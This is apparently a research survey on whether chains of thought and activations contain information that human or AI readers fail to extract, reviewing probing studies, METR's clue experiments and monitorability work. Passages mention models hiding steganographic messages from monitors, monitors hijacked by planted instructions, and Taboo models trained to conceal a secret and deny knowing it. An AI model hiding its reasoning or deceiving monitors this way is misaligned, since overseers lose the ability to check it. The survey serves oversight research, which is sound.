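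The Catalan numbers show how little of a procedure a state may reveal. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can get the next term by multiplying earlier terms in pairs and adding:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

Another program could get 42 from a direct formula, 252 / 6, without using what it has written. Both programs write the same six numbers. Even a reader who knows exactly what each number means can't tell which program wrote them, because the numbers don't contain that information.

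Levy and colleagues warn against two mistakes in reading such text as an explanation. Under the requirement of known presence, only the second is an extraction failure. The first is to assume that the text is complete. A Catalan program could compute two terms at each step and write down only the second, so that 14 never appears. A reader who doesn't report that the program computed 14 has missed nothing in the text. The second mistake is to assume that the text means the same thing to the model as it does to the reader. If the program writes 24 for 14, a reader who reports 24 has misread information that is in the text.

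Language models' chains of thought often explain the procedure the model used, because models learn to imitate human writing, in which people commonly set out their reasoning. A model that writes "3 times 3 is 9" has probably multiplied. But this is only a tendency of current models, so an evaluator who asks about procedure needs evidence that the particular text contains enough information to answer the question.

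### Whether everything is present in some sense

A sceptic could accept the argument but say that its second premise is trivially true. If presence means mutual information, anything that can be calculated from N is present in N, however long the calculation takes.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this point about BERT, a Google language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is almost certainly true. In theory, one could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors must hold as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We therefore know that the information is there before we look for it.

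Their experiments show that information present in this sense may still not be usable. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's vectors and once from much simpler vectors that ignore context. A BERT vector determines which word it stands for, so it must contain all the information in the simpler vector. Yet in six of the languages the probes did worse with BERT. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT's vectors and 0.23 with the simpler ones. By the researchers' theorem, BERT's vectors therefore held at least 0.13 bits of information that the probes failed to extract, even though the researchers had trained 50 models for each estimate and kept the best.

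Hewitt and colleagues reject mutual information as the goal of probing. They imagine a representation that replaces every sentence with its own arbitrary integer. The integers have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's vectors do, but they are useless without the list that matches integers to sentences. If a person without the list couldn't work out a sentence's grammar from its integer, that wouldn't show that they had failed to understand the integer.

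Information should therefore count as present only if some class of readers with realistic limits can use it. For testing whether people understand a model, the natural reader to choose is the model itself. Suppose a chain of thought contains the number 8,051 and the model never does anything that depends on its factors. The factors are then present only to an unlimited reader, and a person who doesn't know them has missed nothing that matters. If the model does factor the number in its next step and acts on the 3 in the factor 83, then the model could use that digit, and the test should detect the disadvantage of a reader who couldn't get it.

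Using the model as the standard for whether information is present also handles deliberate concealment correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that nobody without the key could detect them. The usable information for readers without the key would be zero, so a standard based on what people can extract would count the message as absent. Under the model standard, the message is present and missing it counts as a failure.

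### Whether the reader lacks skill or understanding

The young Pomerance understood the number 8,051 as well as anyone and still failed to answer the question. A reader may fail because they lack background knowledge or reasoning ability. The first premise should therefore be that a reader who fully understands N, and has the knowledge and skill the question requires, can answer any question that N settles.

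The amended argument needs a way to tell the two causes apart. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate them mathematically for monitors that read a chain of thought to predict some property of the model's output. Part of a monitor's error is the information gap, a failure to work out from the text what the model will produce. The rest is elicitation error, a failure to judge the output correctly even if the monitor knew what it was. If a model is about to write code that cheats on its tests, a monitor with an information gap doesn't realise what code is coming, while one with elicitation error could see the code and still not recognise the cheating. The monitor can fall short of the ideal by at most the sum of the two.

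Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger part for current models, which have only a limited ability to hide their reasoning. They give examples of monitors that were distracted by a misleading justification or taken over by instructions planted in the text. If they are right, weak monitors cause many of the failures that look like evidence against the readability of chains of thought.

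As a control, the evaluator can give the reader the same content in plain form and ask the same question. When the Catalan program writes 24, the plain form is 14. A reader who fails with 24 but succeeds with 14 has the necessary skill and failed because of the encoding. When the node is 8,051, the plain form is also 8,051. A reader who cannot factor fails both times, so the evaluator learns nothing about the node from the failure.

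Subtracting ten is so easy that it seems like part of knowing what the program's numbers mean, while undoing a strong cipher is plainly a calculation. The control works less well for cases between these, because it's hard to say where one turns into the other, and for an activation there may be no agreed plain form to compare with. A developer who relies on people to oversee a model is uninformed whether the problem is an information gap or elicitation error, but the remedies differ. Anwar and colleagues suggest training the monitor on examples of the particular model's reasoning to reduce the information gap, and using a more capable monitor, or giving it more time to think, to reduce elicitation error.

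### Whether proof of presence defeats itself

The most awkward objection is that requiring the information to be known to be present may undermine the test. To show that a node holds the information, the evaluator must usually extract it, for example with a trained probe. People can then use the same method to read off the answer, so the test no longer shows that humans cannot extract the information.

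Some evidence shows that information is present without giving people a way to read it. If a model can solve a problem only when it has a particular node, the node must contain something the model needs, but people may still be unable to read it. The same applies when the model itself extracts the information. Anwar and colleagues show that a monitor that uses the monitored model's own predictions has no information gap, which fits an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning is best monitored by itself. People could ask that model what its text means, but they would then be trusting the system they had set out to check.

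A trained probe can prove that a representation holds information, but only the information the probe was trained to find. The circular probes for arithmetic can find the first digit of a sum because researchers labelled thousands of examples with first digits. They cannot detect whether the model treated the sum as a trick question, and nobody would have trained them without already suspecting that the model represented the digit. People who understood the representation could also answer questions they had not prepared for.

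An extraction failure shows only that particular readers failed with particular tools, and a new tool can let them succeed. For example, someone may fail to answer a question about an activation using the logit lens but be able to answer it using a circular probe, and both results would be correct. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which tools the readers may use and report the result only for those readers with those tools.

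There is also a limit on what an extractor can prove. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation:

I(N; V) ≥ H(V) − (the probe's average surprise)

Suppose V is a fair yes-or-no question, and a probe gives its preferred answer a probability of 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its average surprise is 0.47 bits, so the node contains at least 0.53 bits about V. If the probe does no better than a coin flip, the bound is zero, and the node could contain anything from no information about V to the full bit. So if a human reader also fails, the evaluator can't tell from the probe's result whether the reader missed information or there was none to find.

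## How evaluators establish that the information is present

A reader's failure to extract an answer shows that a representation is hard to read only if the evaluator has separate evidence that the answer was there. Researchers get this evidence in five ways: they choose tasks that the model fails without the representation, train a probe on the representation, plant a signal in it, build a model around a known fact, or remove something from the representation and observe how the model's behaviour changes. These methods support different claims, and some provide little evidence about the information that the model itself put there.

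### Tasks the model fails without its chain of thought

If a model reliably fails a problem when it must answer immediately but reliably solves it when it can write first, the writing probably contains information the model needs, whether or not people can read it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) applies the idea to chains of thought, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite it as an example of a possible stress test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, started from an Anthropic test in which the model gets a question too hard for it and a clue that gives away the answer. If the model then answers correctly, it presumably used the clue, and the evaluator checks what the chain of thought shows about how it did so.

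The original test used multiple-choice questions, so a model could get them right by luck. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 such questions with no clues, it got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those 52 right the second time. They replaced the questions with 199 hard maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, and for each model kept only the problems it got wrong in all ten attempts.

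The researchers also wrote harder clues, 131 in all. Some state the answer outright, while others have to be worked out. For example, a fake programmer's note gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To find out which clues needed a chain of thought, the researchers gave each model the clue by itself, told it to output only a number, and repeated this with about a hundred variations. If the model was right at most 1 per cent of the time, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. They dropped any clue that the model couldn't solve at least 95 per cent of the time when it was allowed to write out its reasoning.

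Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B produced 21,272 chains of thought on problems that came with a clue that needed working out. The researchers looked for any that neither mentioned the clue nor showed every major step in working it out. They found three, and even in those the model may have ignored the clue and solved the original problem.

In a second test, the reader, OpenAI's o3 model, had to detect clue use without knowing whether there had been a clue. It saw the maths problem, the chain of thought and the output, but not the prompt. It correctly labelled 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't, for a g-mean² of about 0.96. It did about as well on clues that the models could solve without writing anything, even though the text might then have contained no trace of the clue.

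Some of that success may have come from information outside the chain of thought. The runs with clues used problems that the model had never solved, while the runs without clues used problems it had solved at least once in ten tries. A detector that sees the problem could therefore judge partly by how hard it looks. METR acknowledges that the two sets of prompts came from different distributions. Running the same detector on only the problem and the answer would help check for this.

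The method shows only that the text contains information the model had to write down to reach its answer. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7. The text contains all the arithmetic the model needed, but not the true source of the numbers. Because the model needed to write, evaluators have reason to ask a probe question about the 16, but not about whether the numbers came from a clue, since the model could do the sum without recording that.

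A task can appear to require a chain of thought only because the evaluator didn't try hard enough to get the right answer without one. A long chain of thought also gives the model more token positions at which to compute, so it might improve performance even if the words were irrelevant. This is one reason researchers also delete or replace individual reasoning steps. The result applies only to the model tested, since a stronger model may solve the same task without writing out its reasoning. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 with no written working, so it would presumably have no trouble with 7 + 8 * 2.

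In this study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so the researchers wrote a prompt that pushed it to use them. They note that this may have made the models mention clues more often.

### Probes that work on new data

A trained probe can show that activations contain information about a property, provided its score on new data doesn't come from what it memorised in training.

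*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* uses a selectivity control to measure how much a probe memorises. The probe's real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label.

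A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task but only 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

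On the control task, the vector only identifies the word, and the probe supplies the label it has memorised for that word. A person who hasn't memorised the labels has not missed any information in the vector, as with the sentences replaced by arbitrary integers.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put a price on the dictionary. Suppose that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are K possible labels and t₁ of them in the first block, the total cost is

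t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next. If the vectors have a simple relation to the labels, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. If it has to memorise each word separately, they stay expensive for longer.

On one ELMo layer, a probe scored 97.5 per cent on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9 per cent on random labels, which doesn't look like a big difference. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. A variant that directly counts the size of the probe gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), so its selectivity was negative, but the real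 labels still took far fewer bits to send.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels are a fair control, since their use assumes that a representation can't encode them. The paper's method scored 74.5 per cent on randomly assigned parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The strength of the objection depends on what counts as present. A vector that identifies "dog" determines the word's random label only in the sense that 8,051 determines its factors, which are fixed but still have to be worked out.

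A probe on activations from a chain of thought may be picking up the wording at that point, or how far along the text is. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell which of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, a stretch of reasoning performs. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that knew only the position scored 0.718, one that saw only the words scored 0.849, and the probe on the activations scored 0.937. Only the probe's gain of about 0.09 over the words-only classifier is evidence of anything beyond the wording.

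Researchers can also break the link between the shortcut and the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations at the same position in the chain, so a control probe can still use position but nothing else. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes got 60 per cent fully right, against 36 to 39 per cent for classifiers given only the text.

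*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which works with images, uses the safeguard closest to the idea of known presence. Its probes predicted the colour of the circle labelled A in a diagram from the activation for one small patch of the image. On some patches they reached 100 per cent accuracy by reporting whatever colour was there, whether or not the circle was A. The researchers therefore added diagrams that had no circle A and trained the probes to answer "N/A" for them. If a probe still gives a colour for these diagrams, it is reporting colour without identifying circle A.

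Even a probe that passes such tests may be detecting something broader than its label suggests, such as the model's general uncertainty. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a probe that predicted when a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe easily outperformed text-based classifiers, but it scored 0.760 while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.727. With 135 families of problems, that difference could have been due to chance.

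### Signals that the evaluator plants

When a probe fails to find information, the representation may not contain it or the probe may be too weak. Evaluators can check the probe by adding a signal of known strength to the representation and testing whether the probe detects it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used this check while studying whether activations partway through a chain of thought already contain the final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which the model chooses among several named candidates. They examined the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6 per cent accuracy, where chance was 23.4 per cent. A probe for the final answer had 22.1 per cent accuracy, where chance was 18.6 per cent.

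To see whether the second probe was simply blind, the researchers planted the answer. Each candidate k has its own vector aₖ, and the probe scores it against the activation x as

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where U and V are small matrices that the probe learns. The researchers added the correct candidate's vector to x and retrained the probe. At full dose it found the answer 97.5 per cent of the time, at one tenth of the dose 31.7 per cent, and at about one thirtieth 24.9 per cent. All three are above the 22.1 per cent it had scored with nothing planted, so any natural signal of this kind in Qwen was very weak.

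For Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, the probe again found the planted answer at one tenth of full strength, scoring 28.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent when nothing was planted. At the lowest strength it scored 21.7 per cent, below the score with nothing planted, which gives some idea of the noise. On logical puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark, the probe found the signal at full strength but scored only 17.7 per cent at one tenth, close to the chance level of 17.3 per cent. Failing to find the model's own answer on these puzzles is therefore much weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because the probe would also have missed a planted signal of moderate strength.

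The probe could detect the planted signal and still miss the model's own. It compares an activation with the candidates' vectors, and the researchers planted one of those vectors, so the signal was in about the easiest format for this probe to detect. The model might store its answer in a different direction, or in a form that no such comparison can detect. For example, Gemma 2 2B stores digits as angles on a circle when it computes sums. If an evaluator planted digits as points on a line, a straight-line probe would find them but miss the digits that the model stores.

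Han and colleagues also warn against treating a probe that fails to train as evidence that the information is absent. In a follow-up with a different kind of probe, they tried again to predict which DecisionDepth candidate the model would name next. For Qwen3-8B, one run's training error ended higher than it started, and the errors of all the runs stayed close to what guessing would give. The researchers refused to calculate accuracies for that part of the experiment, which would probably have looked like evidence that the information was absent.

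Evaluators can also ask a probe question about a signal they planted themselves, so they are certain it is present. This tests whether readers can find that kind of signal, which may be quite unlike anything the model produces.

### Models built around a known fact

Evaluators can also ensure that a model holds a fact by training it in. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes three families of models trained to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The second family tailors its answers to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, without revealing them. Other researchers have used the same approach for broader secrets, such as a hidden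 objective.

The researchers checked that the training had worked by giving each model a task that required knowing the secret. For instance, they asked the Taboo models to give hints about a word of their choice and checked whether they chose the secret one. The trained models did about as well as an untrained model with the secret in its prompt, while untrained models without the secret performed at or near chance. The Taboo training data contained hints but never the secret word itself, so the models had to infer it.

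This establishes that the model has learned the word, but not that any particular activation contains it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the word is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. The model computes its activations afresh from those weights and the text so far. A Taboo model asked for the boiling point of water need not represent "gold" at all, and it can refuse a direct request for the secret without retrieving it. Cywiński and colleagues think this is why tools that read activations did poorly on direct questions, and conclude that the secret is represented in only a fraction of those runs. Their explanation is plausible, but weak tools would have produced the same result.

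Later work on Taboo models finds large differences between positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbalizer the difference between a trained model's activation and the original model's at the same point. The secret word came up most often at positions before the user's message, and the model's own turn was the least informative. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbalizer named the secret at only 14 to 27 per cent of positions across twelve models. These figures alone don't show how many of the other activations lacked the word and how many contained it without the verbalizer naming it. An evaluator who picks one activation at random from a Taboo model therefore can't count a reader's failure to find the word as an extraction failure.

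It is better to examine the activations when the model has to use its secret, such as when it is giving a hint. But a reader might then guess the word from the hint, so a fair test compares the results with those of a reader who sees only the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues made this comparison and found that information from the activations helped in most settings. Applying the same tools to the original model's activations generally didn't help, except with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode.

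Training can also make a secret unnaturally easy to find. An early version of the experiment trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. Their activations became biased towards the secret, which made the tools for reading activations look much better on the Taboo models than they should have. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat data. A secret that a model learns gradually over long training might be more spread out and harder to read.

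### Deleting the content

Finding information in a model's representations does not show that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property in *Amnesic Probing* by removing that property from BERT's vectors and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

They first trained a linear probe, with weights W, to predict the property from a vector h. They then replaced h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that

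WPh = 0

which leaves that probe with nothing to read. A new probe might still find the property in another direction, so they trained one, removed what it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for words that BERT could see in the sentence.

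| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

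BERT clearly relied on information about the twelve basic parts of speech, since removing it from the vectors did far more damage than removing random directions. The vectors also clearly held information about where phrases start, which a probe could find 85 per cent of the time, but removing it did no harm. A human reader who couldn't find phrase boundaries in these vectors would be missing something that BERT did not need at that point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might still have used the boundaries in an earlier layer.

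The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. The researchers also gave the removed labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. This fully restored performance for the basic parts of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the procedure had evidently removed more than the labels.

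A deletion that leaves the model's performance unchanged is weaker evidence than one that harms it. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so the model may go on using the same information in a nonlinear form. The model may also keep using the information if too little is deleted, which is why *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. A model may be able to use information in a form that the probe can't detect, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that the model cannot be using the information if a probe does no better than chance.

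Evaluators need to check that the intervention works. When Han and colleagues tried to push activations towards a different candidate, they first tested the method at the point where the model writes its answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of that experiment. When they instead swapped in the whole activation from just before another candidate's name, the model named that candidate next 70 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. Researchers can also intervene on text by deleting or paraphrasing reasoning steps.

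The five methods differ most in what they allow an evaluator to say when a reader then fails.

| Method | What success establishes | Main ways it can mislead | What a reader's failure then means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task that needs the representation | The representation carries something the model needs | Extra tokens may help whatever they say, and the model may be able to do without them | The reader missed something, if the question is about a step the model needed |
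| Trained probe on new data | The activation contains information about the property | The probe may memorise, or use wording, position or a related property | The reader missed information that the probe could get, whether or not the model uses it |
| Planted signal | The reader or probe can be tested on content that is certainly there | The model's own code may look quite different | The reader can't find this kind of signal at this strength |
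| Model built around a known fact | The model knows the fact | The fact may be in the weights but not in the activation examined | Little, without evidence about that activation |
| Deletion | The model uses the content at that point | Deletion may damage other content or leave copies behind | The reader missed something the model relies on |

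## What readers of a chain of thought miss

People often do little better than guess when researchers ask them how a model used its chain of thought or what it will do next. Levy and colleagues found this in 2025 when they asked which earlier sentence a later one depended on. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found much the same, first with language models as readers and then with people, when they asked questions such as whether the model was about to stop reasoning. A wrong answer counts as a failure to extract information only if the text contained the right answer, and the evidence for that varies a lot from question to question.

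### Which earlier sentence mattered

Levy and colleagues tested 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions about chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B had written for 15 GSM8K problems. Both models solved every problem, and the maths was easy enough for participants to concentrate on how the text fitted together.

The researchers found the right answers by deleting sentences. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left all the others in place, and had the model write the target again. If q is the problem and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, then sentence c matters to the target when

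M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) ≠ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where ≠ means that the two results differ in meaning. A language model rated how similar they were on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or lower counted as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and the researchers dropped the cases in between. They set the model always to pick its most likely next token, so that only the deletion could cause a difference. For the same reason they never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written that sentence again.

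Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which mattered. As a hint, participants saw the start of what the model wrote when that sentence was missing.

In the question about James's sprints, the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Option A remarks that James is doing sprints. Option B restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Option C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and option D is "First, let's understand the components here." According to the hint, the model would otherwise have begun "So first, maybe I should find". The right answer is C. Deleting B makes no difference, though a reader might choose it because it is the only option that contains the number 60. The model can presumably still read the sprint length in the problem. Deleting D also leaves the target unchanged, even though D serves much the same purpose as C in the text.

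Participants answered 29.0 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. With 80 participants, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the small advantage over guessing is probably real for these 50 questions. A scientific background, a higher degree, familiarity with reasoning models and more time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

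Pooling people's judgments helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of the majority vote on these questions as 42 per cent, but its results section gives 40. The lower figure fits, since 10 out of 25 is 40 per cent and no whole number out of 25 gives 42. Random choices would get 10 or more right about 7 per cent of the time.

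Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek's texts (37.8 per cent) than on Qwen's (20.9 per cent). Their score on Qwen's texts was worse than chance, so they were following a rule that led them away from the right answer. The published examples suggest that they looked for the sentence whose content the target uses. This works when the target is a calculation. For example, most people correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16" as the sentence behind "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4". It fails when the target is a remark that carries no content. In a DeepSeek text about discounted glasses, the target was "Wait, is that right?", and most people chose the line that works out the discounted price. The right answer was the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight on to state the total.

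### Whether the text contained the answer

The text about the glasses doesn't indicate that "Okay, let's see" would lead DeepSeek to question its answer 17 sentences later. The question is about how the model uses what it has written. Another model might continue the same sentences differently, so the right answer depends on the model as well as on the text.

The text and the model together determine the answer, much as 8,051 determines its factors, but the only sure way to find it is to run the model twice. The model doesn't do this when it writes the target, and it has no need to work out what it would have written without some earlier sentence. So even if we use the model as the standard for what counts as present, the experiment gives no evidence that the information was there.

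The labels may also reflect very small effects. A model that always picks the most likely token will switch from one sentence to another if a deletion changes their probabilities from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51. The test treats this the same as complete dependence, and even a reader who understood every word could not tell that the choice was so close.

The 29 per cent therefore supports the claim that people can't tell by reading which parts of a chain of thought the model depended on. It is not a failure to extract information. In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues describe the result similarly, as a failure to identify causal relations in how the text was generated. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a chain of thought to explain an answer. But the original paper also concludes that these models are a new kind of language user, and evidence that the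 sentences hold something readers overlook would help support that conclusion.

If a text-only classifier trained on thousands of such deletions chose the right sentence 80 per cent of the time on new problems, the text would have to contain the answer, and people would have missed it.

### Nine tasks and four criteria

Ivanova and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind on nine tasks. A predecessor, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, had five tasks: predicting when reasoning ends, predicting self-destructive behaviour, estimating how undecided the model is, identifying sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and flagging unusual answers. Nearly all of the nine tasks use text generated by Qwen3-32B, and the main reader is GPT-5.2.

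The researchers wanted each task to be objective, nontrivial, tractable and free of confounders. A task is objective if somebody else could reproduce its labels, and a single run of the model is not enough to ensure that. Suppose the question is whether a model will pick a number up to 50 when choosing from 1 to 100. It might pick 37 in one run and 86 in the next, even if it tends to pick low numbers. The researchers therefore ran the model many times from the same point and based the label on all the results.

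A task is nontrivial if existing methods, especially a language model that reads the text, don't already solve it on new kinds of data. It is free of confounders if nothing irrelevant reveals the answer. One task is to judge whether a model followed a hint from a Stanford professor. In an early version, the professor was sometimes wrong, and readers could do extremely well by checking whether the model's answer was correct, so the professor is always right in the final version.

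A task is tractable if an all-powerful interpretability agent could in principle get a perfect score on it. This would be impossible if the information were missing from what the agent can examine, so tractability serves the same purpose as known presence. It is a weaker requirement in two ways. It requires only that a perfect score be possible, without evidence that the information is present. It also allows the agent to examine activations, so a task could be tractable even if nobody could answer it from the text.

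The table lists the tasks. Most of the scores are g-mean², on which coin-flipping gets 0.25.

| What the reader has to predict | Where the right answer comes from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | 50 continuations from the same point | Trained probes far ahead of GPT-5.2 |
| Will Gemma 3 27B use a command to delete itself in its next reply? | 30 continuations | Two kinds of probe best, GPT-5.2 moderately above chance |
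| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model reports afterwards? | 15 conversations with the reasoning fixed, 100 without | Every method near chance on new kinds of data |
| Did the model agree with the user only because the user had stated a view? | 50 runs with the view, 50 without | Good scores on familiar data, but probes and GPT-5.2 fell to chance on new data |
| Did the model defer to the professor? | 50 runs with the hint, 50 without | GPT-5.2 best on familiar data (0.77), a probe best on new data (0.67) |
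| Is this an answer that the model rarely gives? | 200 runs | Nearly every method close to chance |
| Is this reasoning longer or shorter than usual for the problem? | 200 runs | GPT-5.2 and one kind of probe best |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | An answer forced after each sentence | A probe best on familiar data, but every method failed on new data |
| Which few sentences preserve the model's answer if the rest go? | Answers from the full and shortened texts | No method did well |

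The later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers. They often did no better than chance, and neither did leading language models, even with optimised prompts. A combination of all the methods, chosen by its results on familiar data and scored on new data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks, so it had information they did not pick up. But the combination included probes on activations and had learned from labelled examples, so its lead doesn't show that people overlooked something in the text.

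### Predicting when the model will stop

Of the nine tasks, predicting when reasoning ends is the clearest case of readers missing something. Qwen3-32B often keeps checking an answer long after finding it. On a problem about nine baseball players who order ice cream, it worked out the answer, 16, and then checked it 13 times without changing the answer.

The reader sees the chain of thought up to some point and predicts whether the model will stop within the next 100 tokens. To label a point, Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations from it. The label is yes if the model stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of them. It is no if, in at least 45, the model either went on for more than 200 tokens or never stopped. The researchers discarded all remaining points, which leaves almost no borderline cases near the 100-token cutoff. The 20-token minimum excludes points where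 the model had already begun to finish.

All the test points come just before a passage in which the model states an answer, so the points labelled "no" also look like endings. A long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end, so a classifier could have used length to guess the label. To prevent this, the researchers balanced yes and no cases within each 500-token band of length. They also balanced them within each problem, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by learning which problems Qwen finishes quickly.

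The classifiers learned from about 46,000 examples with labels that were easier to produce, based on how far each point was from where a single run had stopped. For the out-of-distribution test, those examples came from chemistry, reading comprehension, ethical dilemmas and mixed reasoning problems, while the test points came from maths puzzles. All three kinds of trained probe had an AUROC above 0.90; random guessing would give 0.5.

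GPT-5.2 scored below chance on g-mean² because it was strongly biased towards answering yes, and after seeing a few labelled examples it always did. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold for answering yes. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62. The test had only 58 points, so each figure could be off by several hundredths, but the gap is about 0.3.

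The bias is understandable, because a person who wrote "Therefore, the answer is 16" would normally be about to stop. A reader can do better only by knowing how Qwen writes when it is actually finishing, and GPT-5.2 had little chance to learn that.

### What a classifier's success proves

The probes had access to activations, which GPT-5.2 did not, so their success can't by itself show that GPT-5.2 missed something in the text. A word-frequency classifier gives better evidence. The researchers used TF-IDF, a standard way to turn a text into a list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase. In its basic form the number is

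(how often the word appears in this text) × log(D / number of texts that contain it)

where D is the number of texts in the collection. A word that appears everywhere gets a weight near zero, and a rarer word counts for more. A simple classifier then learns which words go with yes and which with no. It has no access to the model and no grasp of the argument.

This classifier, too, did far better than GPT-5.2 at predicting when Qwen would stop. Its only input was the chain of thought, so the signal must be in the text. GPT-5.2's failure on this task therefore meets the condition that the information is known to be present.

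This is a mild extraction failure, however. The classifier had learned from tens of thousands of examples, while GPT-5.2 saw a handful at most. Ivanova and colleagues tried only this language model, at medium reasoning effort and with several versions of the prompt, and they don't claim that every language model would fail. A person who read a few thousand of Qwen's chains of thought might well learn the same signs. The readers probably lacked familiarity with Qwen's habits, and nothing in the result suggests that its sentences have a hidden meaning.

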